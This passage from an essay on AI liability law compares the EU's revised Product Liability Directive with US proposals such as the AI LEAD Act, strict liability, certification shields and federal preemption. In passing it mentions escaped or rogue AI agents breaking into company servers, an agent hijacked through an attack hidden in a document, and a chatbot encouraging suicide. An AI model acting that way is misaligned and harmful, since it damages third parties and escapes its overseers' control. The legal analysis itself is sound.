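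The 1985 rules still apply to earlier products, even if the injury happens years later. Those rules do not mention software, so lawyers can still argue over whether a model released in November 2026, such as Claude Fable 5.2, is a product. They also lack the new law's provisions on disclosure, presumptions and continuing control.

The cut-off date is harder to apply to a hosted model than to a car. EU product law normally treats each item separately, so a car that goes on sale in 2027 comes under the new rules even if the same model was on sale in 2025. Someone who subscribes to Fable 5.2 in January 2027 gets access to software that other people have used since November 2026. A court could treat the subscription as a new supply, or treat the running model as a single product that reached the market only once.

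An older model can also become a new product through a substantial modification. Unless a product safety rule sets a different threshold, a change is substantial only if it alters the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's first risk assessment did not foresee. The change must also create a new hazard, change the existing one or increase the risk. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) suggests that any substantial modification or update after the cut-off may bring an older product under the new rules, but this is too broad if it includes routine updates.

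If the hypothetical company added the longer limit to a model from 2025, the rise in misuse from 2% to 20% would clearly meet the second condition. Whether the change met the first would depend on the company's original risk assessment. If the assessment described the longer limit, the company could argue that the change was foreseen and that the old law still applied, but the same document would show that it had considered the danger early on. A completely new model released under an old product name should count as new on either reading.

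A victim normally has three years to sue from the time she knows, or should know, about the damage, the defect and the company responsible. She loses that right ten years after the product reached the market, or after 25 years if a personal injury was slow to appear. A substantial modification to the product restarts the ten- or 25-year limit.

### Which countries have adopted it?

A directive binds member states, so each has to pass its own law before a person can rely on the new rules against a company. The deadline is 9 December 2026, and at least four states had passed their laws by early that month. Reed Smith reports that Hungary was first, in December 2025, and that Lithuania and Croatia followed in the summer of 2026. Germany's parliament voted for its law on 8 October, and the government published it on 27 October, according to Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*.

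Other countries will be late. Austria finished consulting on a draft only on 12 November, and Januschewsky found no government bill before its parliament on 4 December. In August, Reed Smith knew of no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain. The Commission can take late states to court. It usually starts with a letter giving the government two months to reply, as it did in September over several other directives, according to The Brussels Times' *EU targets majority of member states for missed deadlines on key reforms* (2026).

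That does little for a person who is hurt in the meantime. The judge in her case must interpret existing national law in line with the Directive as far as possible, but cannot apply the Directive itself against a private company. She may be able to claim compensation from the state for its delay, but that would require a second lawsuit.

The national laws should differ little, since states may depart from the Directive only where it allows them to, but some may have gone further. Reed Smith points out that the Finnish and Swedish proposals use less demanding language than "excessive difficulties", so claimants there might obtain the presumptions more easily. How judges will apply the common text is also uncertain, and matters more. No court has yet decided a case under the new rules, and Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, expects that courts will have to work out when a software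 error justifies compensation.

### The AI Liability Directive that the EU abandoned

In 2022 the Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for people whose losses fall outside product liability. It would have kept each country's fault rules but made claims under them easier to prove. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. If a claimant proved that a company had breached a duty of care meant to prevent the damage, and it was reasonably likely that the breach had influenced what the AI system did, the court would have presumed a causal link between the breach and the system's behaviour. For systems that were not high-risk, the presumption would have applied only where the link was excessively difficult to prove.

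The proposal covered any loss that national fault law recognises, and both individuals and companies could have used it. It could have helped several claimants in the table above who get nothing under the Product Liability Directive, including the rejected job applicant and the company with the hacked servers. They would still have had to prove fault, and the documented misuse trend would have been good evidence of it. The disclosure rule would have been less useful against general-purpose chatbots, since most are not high-risk.

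The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law. These victims now depend on national fault rules, which differ widely. French law allows damages for almost any loss that a person's fault causes, so someone whose savings were stolen with a model's help could at least bring a claim against the developer. Germany's general negligence provision does not normally cover purely financial loss, so the same victim would have to show that the developer broke a protective statute or deliberately caused harm in an immoral way. German law does protect health, property and personality rights, and if a defective product has harmed one of these, German courts require the manufacturer to prove that it was not at fault. Manufacturers also have a duty under German law to monitor products after sale. Under France's general fault rule, the claimant has to prove fault. In either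 country, the claimant usually cannot rely on the disclosure rules and presumptions of the Product Liability Directive.

The agent break-ins of summer 2026 revived the argument over the EU's withdrawal of its proposed AI liability rules. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a debate in the European Parliament that October. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wanted a liability law that also covers testing and development. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full set of rules, parts of which have yet to take effect.

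Kokalari's reply is a fair objection to more safety requirements, but it doesn't address compensation, which the AI Act leaves to other laws. The gap is widest for businesses. If an escaped agent damages a European company's servers, the company cannot use the Product Liability Directive at all. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, that several members of the Parliament worry that neither the public nor European companies are fully protected when large developers run harmful experiments.

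Only the Commission can formally propose a replacement. Its vice-president for technology, Henna Virkkunen, said in October that the AI Act was enough to address the risks of autonomous agents.

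## How would American reform proposals change the answer?

Congress has passed nothing comparable to the EU's Product Liability Directive, but its members have written several proposals. Some would put product liability for AI into federal law, some would hold developers liable even if they were careful, and others would protect developers from lawsuits over what their users do. These proposals would lead to very different outcomes for the hypothetical company that raised its input limit without a filter after its testers measured a rise in successful misuse from 2% to 20%.

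### The AI LEAD Act

In September 2025 Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced S. 2937, the U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (2025). Like the EU's directive, it treats AI systems as products. It would create a federal claim that individuals, groups of individuals and attorneys general could bring against a developer on any of four grounds:

1. The developer did not take reasonable care over the design.
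2. It did not take reasonable care over instructions or warnings.
3. The product did not live up to an express promise about it.
4. The product was defective and unreasonably dangerous "when used or misused in a reasonably foreseeable manner".

The company could no longer argue that its model was a service, and it could hardly call the misuse unforeseeable after measuring it. The bill also covers more kinds of harm than the EU's directive, including financial loss, damage to reputation and emotional distress. The victim of a bank theft or the subject of a fake sexual image could sue without a medical diagnosis. A business might not be able to sue if an AI agent broke into its servers, because the bill does not list businesses among those who may bring a claim, although one of its headings refers to harm to a "business or consumer".

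A plaintiff who sues over careless design must prove that a reasonable alternative design existed when the developer distributed the product. The company's own filter test would be strong evidence of that. She does not need to prove an alternative if the design was "manifestly unreasonable". Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* points out that the bill does not define this term. Courts would probably limit it to products of very low social value, as the Restatement's commentary does, and a longer input limit is too useful to qualify.

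The fourth ground is harder to interpret. Its wording comes largely from the Restatement of 1965, and it makes the developer liable even if the developer took "all possible care". The alternative-design requirement comes from the Restatement of 1998, and the bill applies it only to the first ground. A plaintiff could therefore argue that she doesn't have to propose a safer design under the fourth. The developer would reply that nobody can call a design defective without comparing it with another. The dispute matters most to a developer that measured growing misuse but found no workable fix, because it would probably win on the first ground but might lose on the fourth.

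A user who deliberately misuses a product contrary to its intended use would also be liable if the misuse is "the proximate cause" of the harm. The better reading is that a victim can sue both the user and the developer, because the four grounds require only that the developer's failing be "a proximate cause" and another section deals with cases where both contributed. A developer might still argue that the user is solely responsible when the misuse is "the proximate cause".

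Two details of the bill would affect developers differently depending on how they release a model. On the fourth ground, a developer is not liable for harm caused solely by a substantial modification, but only if the developer neither authorised nor reasonably anticipated the change. Publishers of open-weight models know that people remove safeguards, so they would struggle to use this defence. The bill contains no separate duty to warn after sale, but its test for warnings is what the developer knew when the product "left the developer's control", and a hosted model arguably never leaves that control.

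The bill defines design to include testing, auditing and unexpected behaviour. That partly answers Ramakrishnan's worry that a product claim draws jurors' attention away from how a company tested its model. A company could also be careless simply by not testing. But the bill gives no credit to a company that tests well and publishes the results, and it leaves state claims for punitive damages in place. Companies would find it harder to avoid measuring misuse, and a company that ignored what it measured would face no less legal risk than it does now.

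The bill would also leave some existing defences in place. It makes no exception to Section 230 and could not override the First Amendment, though one of its findings describes a framework that works "without implicating expressive speech". It would preempt state law only where the two conflict, and states could adopt stronger protections.

The sponsors' summary, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, emphasises that the bill would not prescribe how companies make their systems safe. The bill's most vulnerable provision is probably the one that would apply it to any suit filed after it became law, even if the harm came earlier. Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* says this could raise concerns about due process and fairness. Supporters can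 reply that developers already owed reasonable care under state law, so the first two grounds would seldom surprise them. That reply is weaker for the fourth ground and for losses that many state courts would not compensate.

The bill went to the Senate Judiciary Committee, and at the end of August 2026 PolicyRisk's *AI LEAD Act* still listed it as introduced. It will lapse if it has not become law when the 119th Congress ends on 3 January 2027. A member of the next Congress would then have to reintroduce it, and Durbin, its lead sponsor, is retiring. Its approach may continue in other proposals. According to Latham & Watkins, a law firm, a discussion draft by Senator Marsha Blackburn would also create a federal liability framework and a duty of care for chatbot developers. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Design Requirements Act*, a state bill, says that developers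 have an obligation to make their systems safe "when used in reasonably foreseeable ways".

### Liability without carelessness

In most negligence cases, the plaintiff has to name something the developer should have done. Gabriel Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that this is too much to ask when the technology is so poorly understood. The most valuable precaution might be to research further why a model misbehaves, or to delay its release, and a jury would struggle to judge whether a company should have done either. He proposes that courts treat training and deploying the most advanced models as an abnormally dangerous activity. The developer would then pay for the harm no matter how careful it had been, so it would have a reason to take every precaution that cost less than the harm it prevented, including precautions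 that no plaintiff could prove it should have taken.

Strict liability would also change the incentive to test. The table uses the earlier example of an invented company whose $45 million filter reduces yearly harm from $100 million to $5 million. The negligence column repeats the earlier figures. The strict liability column assumes that victims recover 60% of their losses from any developer, since they no longer have to prove carelessness, and that juries still double the damages against a developer that knew about the misuse.

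| Developer | Yearly cost under negligence | Yearly cost under strict liability |
|---|---|---|
| Tests and adds the filter | $45.5 million | $48 million |
| Tests and ships without it | $120 million | $120 million |
| Does not test | $30 million | $60 million |

Not testing was the cheapest choice under negligence, but under strict liability it costs $12 million more than testing and adding the filter. This assumes that victims can prove causation as well against a developer that kept no records as against one that did. If missing records reduced their recoveries to less than 48% of the harm, not testing would again be cheapest. Ramakrishnan's warning that strict liability gives companies more reason not to learn what their models caused is therefore a real objection, though requiring companies to keep usage logs could partly address it.

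Weil's second proposal concerns disasters too large for any company to pay for. He would allow punitive damages in smaller cases that resemble such a disaster, even without malice or recklessness. Suppose, with invented figures, that a release carries a one in 10,000 chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe and a one in ten chance of a related accident costing $100 million. The expected loss from the catastrophe is $1 billion, but the company would go bankrupt long before it paid for the damage. A court could make the company account for that risk by adding $10 billion to the award in the smaller accident, because a one in ten chance of paying $10 billion is also an expected loss of $1 billion. Weil would also require developers to carry insurance so that they could pay such awards.

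That award would be 100 times the compensation, far above the single-digit multiple that the Supreme Court normally allows. Supporters of Weil's proposal can answer that the Court has sometimes compared a punitive award with the likely harm as well as the actual harm. But a jury would still need to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened, and experts could easily disagree about it by a factor of a thousand. A measured misuse trend would help with only one part of that estimate, the chance that an attempt at misuse succeeds.

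The most serious objection to strict liability in general is Ramakrishnan's point that developers earn only part of the value their models create. In the invented example, doing without the feature would cost society $300 million a year, and at the lower injury rate the feature causes $10 million of harm. If the developer earned only $8 million a year from the feature and had to pay for all the harm, it would withdraw the feature even though its value far exceeded the harm. Under negligence, the developer would keep the feature and the victims would bear their own losses. Strict liability is fairer to the victims, since the people who benefit from the feature are mostly not the people it hurts.

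The case for changing the liability standard is weakest when a developer has measured a misuse trend. The developer knows about the danger, the missing filter is easy to identify, and an ordinary jury can weigh the filter's cost against its benefit. Weil's proposal would make more difference when a model does something nobody predicted and nobody can say which precaution would have stopped it.

Recent bills mainly address cases of that kind, in which AI agents act on their own. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reports Weil's warning that agents could do things that would be crimes if a human did them, and that no one would be liable under current law. The same article describes a draft by Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, that would make developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls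 out AI liability proposal*, calls it the CLAIM Act and reports that it would make it easier for third parties to sue when agents cause harm.

A narrower bill from Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, would make developers liable if they failed to place reasonable limits on their models' hacking abilities. *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reports that the bill provides for criminal as well as civil liability. Because the bill requires only reasonable limits, a developer could use good test results in its defence. Such results would be much less useful in court under Trahan's draft, although they would still help the developer avoid the harm. *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (Roll Call, 2026) describes Hawley as at odds with much of the Republican Party, his own, and the White House on this issue.

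### Inferring carelessness from a malfunction

Instead of strict liability, Ramakrishnan proposes making carelessness easier to prove. Product law already has a malfunction doctrine for accidents whose cause nobody can reconstruct. If a nearly new television bursts into flames in normal use, a jury may infer that it was defective without evidence of which part failed. The AI LEAD Act would apply this rule to AI when an incident is of a kind that ordinarily results from a defect and was not solely due to other causes.

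Ramakrishnan proposes letting jurors infer carelessness from a model's plainly unacceptable behaviour, which would bring a similar doctrine into negligence. Relatives suing over a suicide that a chatbot had encouraged would not have to explain how the company trained the model or which test it skipped. They also would not have to prove that anyone had sold the model, because theirs would not be a product claim. The proposal would address much of Weil's complaint about proof, and the developer would still not be liable for a reasonable answer that happened to contribute to an injury.

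The doctrine permits an inference of negligence but does not require it, and the developer can rebut it with evidence of what it did to prevent the model's bad behaviour. This answers critics who might say that a single terrible conversation proves little because even the most careful developer's model will sometimes behave badly. Good test records would be valuable evidence, so the doctrine gives developers a more direct reward for measuring misuse than strict liability does, provided they acted on what they found.

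When someone misuses a model deliberately, the strength of the inference that its developer was careless depends on how much more often careless developers' models fail. Suppose half of all developers use a filter that lets 1% of misuse attempts succeed, the other half use no filter and let 20% succeed, and attackers choose between their models at random. If a single attempt succeeds, the odds are 20 to 1 that the model had no filter. But an attacker who is willing to make 100 attempts will succeed against a filtered model 63% of the time and against an unfiltered one almost always, so the odds fall to about 1.6 to 1. If two thirds of developers used the filter, a successful attack by someone that persistent would more likely than not have involved a careful developer. Jurors should therefore hear how long the attacker tried before they infer anything from his success.

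### Protection in return for certification or disclosure

Dean Ball, a policy analyst who has advised the White House on AI, proposes protecting certified developers from tort claims over their customers' misuse of their models. Under the plan in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the government would authorise private bodies to set safety standards and certify developers that meet them. Joining would be voluntary.

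If the hypothetical company were certified, a stranger injured by one of its users would have no claim against it, even if she had the March test results. A sensible certifier would refuse to certify a release with a known 20% misuse rate and no filter, so the value of the system depends on how demanding the certifiers are. They would depend on developers for business and might compete by being lenient. Ball answers that the government would supervise the certifiers and could revoke the authority of a lax one, which would also end the protection of every developer it had certified. Developers would then have some reason to avoid a certifier with a poor reputation. But it is doubtful that the government would expose several large companies to lawsuits at once.

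This approach can reward measurement, because a certifier can require tests and the results no longer expose the developer to damages. But the reward is worth only as much as the liability it removes. In the invented example, a developer that tests and adds the filter owes only $0.5 million in compensation under negligence, so certification saves it very little. A developer that does not test pays $30 million under negligence and would have to spend $45 million on the filter to be certified, so it would not volunteer. Under strict liability the same developer faces $60 million, and certification becomes attractive. ARI's *AI Liability Report* (2025) suggests investigating how different approaches to liability could work together, and one reason to do so is that the incentive to seek certification depends on how much liability a developer expects without it.

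The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in 2025, would protect developers when licensed professionals such as doctors, lawyers and engineers use their systems at work. The protection would depend on disclosure instead of certification. PYMNTS, a business news site, reports that a developer could claim the protection only if it published a model card and key design specifications. The developer would also have to document known failure modes and keep that documentation up to date.

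Lummis's proposal would cover few of the misuse cases in court, since a stalker or a teenager in distress is not a professional serving a client. It might apply if an outsider hijacked a law firm's agent and the firm's client sued the developer. The obvious objection is that the client would lose a claim against the company best able to fix the weakness. The proposal depends on the lawyer being able to read the model card, decide whether to trust the system and answer for the result, usually with malpractice insurance. That is reasonable for a mistake she could have spotted, but she can't see an attack hidden in a document that the agent reads before she does.

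The RISE Act rewards developers more for disclosing failures than for testing for them. A developer that had tested little could publish a short list of failures and claim the same protection as one that had tested widely and had a long list to disclose. Requiring a minimum set of tests would correct this.

### Barring claims over a third party's crime

The simplest proposal would protect developers without requiring anything from them in return. The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026) recommends that Congress bar states from acting to "penalize AI developers for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models". It also recommends that Congress override state AI laws that impose "undue burdens". States could still enforce general laws against developers, including child protection, consumer protection and fraud laws.

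It is unclear whether "penalize" would include ordinary damages. Negligence is a law of general applicability, and compensation is not usually called a penalty, so a court could read the recommendation as covering only fines and special AI statutes. A broad reading would defeat most claims by strangers whom a user attacks. It would also treat claims arising from the same conversations differently. In the suits over Suzanne Adams and her son, it would apply to the claim over her killing, which was a crime by a third party, but not to the claim over his suicide. If a criminal hijacked a customer's agent, the customer might also lose her claim, even though she had misused nothing.

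Jenner & Block's *Takeaways from the White House's Framework for Artificial Intelligence* compares the possible shield with the statutory defences of gun manufacturers. The 2005 gun statute allows some claims over defective designs, but if somebody fired the gun in a deliberate criminal act, it treats that act as the sole proximate cause. An AI law with the same clause would make the company's March results almost irrelevant in a stranger's suit, and neither the size of the misuse trend nor the price of the filter would matter.

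Negligence law already protects a careful developer from liability for misuse that nobody could have prevented at low cost, so an unconditional bar on liability would add protection mainly for developers that left out a safeguard worth its cost. Supporters of the bar can argue that the criminal is the real wrongdoer, and that a company shouldn't have to answer for every use of a tool with millions of honest customers. That is a good argument for the protection careful developers already have. Under the bar, developers would no longer risk liability by recording bad results, but they would also lose much of their reason to look for them.

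Tran (2026), in *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?*, argues that the line between a design duty and liability for a user's conduct is often unclear, because a generative model's output depends on both its design and its user. She expects specific requirements to survive, such as California's rule that companion chatbots must have crisis-prevention protocols. When misuse grows after release, the most important duties are to keep monitoring use and adapt safeguards. A state law imposing those duties would be less likely to survive, because a developer could argue that the state was really penalising it for what users did.

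The administration has since spoken more favorably of liability. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead AI adviser, prefer existing liability law to new safety rules. Bessent told Congress in September that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". This position is hard to reconcile with the March recommendation when a user commits the crime, but easier when an AI agent causes harm on its own, since there may be no unlawful third party to blame.

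### Overriding state safety laws

Other federal proposals would override state AI safety statutes without expressly limiting claims for damages. One is a confidential draft that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, which Politico published on 16 October 2026. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the draft would override state rules on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, but not child-safety or civil-rights laws. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) lists California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act among the statutes the draft would displace, and says the FRONTIER Act, which Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced in July, would do much the same.

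Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, said the draft "preserves the role of state common law on liability" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). The draft would let the government seek a court order against a model only for very large risks, such as an imminent threat to more than 50 people. Cimino said this threshold does not absolve companies of liability for smaller harms. If he is right, a person injured by the hypothetical company's longer limit could still sue for negligence or a design defect. She could no longer cite a breach of SB 53 as evidence of carelessness, though she might cite a breach of the federal rules that replaced it.

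How much of her claim survived would depend on the exact wording. Cimino mentioned federal rules for high-risk medical devices as a precedent for overriding state law. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that those rules barred a patient's negligence and strict liability claims over a federally approved device, because a jury's verdict can impose a "requirement" just as a statute can. An express exception for lawsuits helps preserve claims but is not always enough. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Court rejected a claim that a car should have had an airbag, even though under the federal statute meeting a safety standard did not exempt anyone from common-law liability. The Court reasoned that the claim conflicted with a federal policy of letting carmakers choose among several kinds of protection. A developer could make a similar argument if a federal AI law deliberately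 left the choice of safeguards to companies.

Court orders are more clearly at risk than damages. Hashim reports that Anthropic's draft, unlike the FRONTIER Act, would stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. A plaintiff who feared a biological attack could not ask a state court to shut the model down, though she could presumably still ask it to close a dangerous user's account. Anthropic has called its wording on state law "not precise enough" and said it will revise it.

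The draft would require independent evaluators to check developers' models, so a large developer could not stay unaware of catastrophic risks by choosing not to look for them. The developer could pay its evaluator, as long as the fee did not depend on the result, and evaluators could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, objected that evaluators would compete to offer the least troublesome audit at the lowest price. Cimino has said that states should keep a role in setting standards for evaluators. It would help if the revised text gave them that role.

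Senate negotiators have discussed a bill that would place a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Much would depend on which risks the duty covered. *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026) describes a requirement to reduce known major risks. Under that requirement, the hypothetical company would have had to act on its March results if the risk was major enough. A competitor that had never run the test could say it knew of no risk, unless the final text also covered risks that a careful developer would have discovered.
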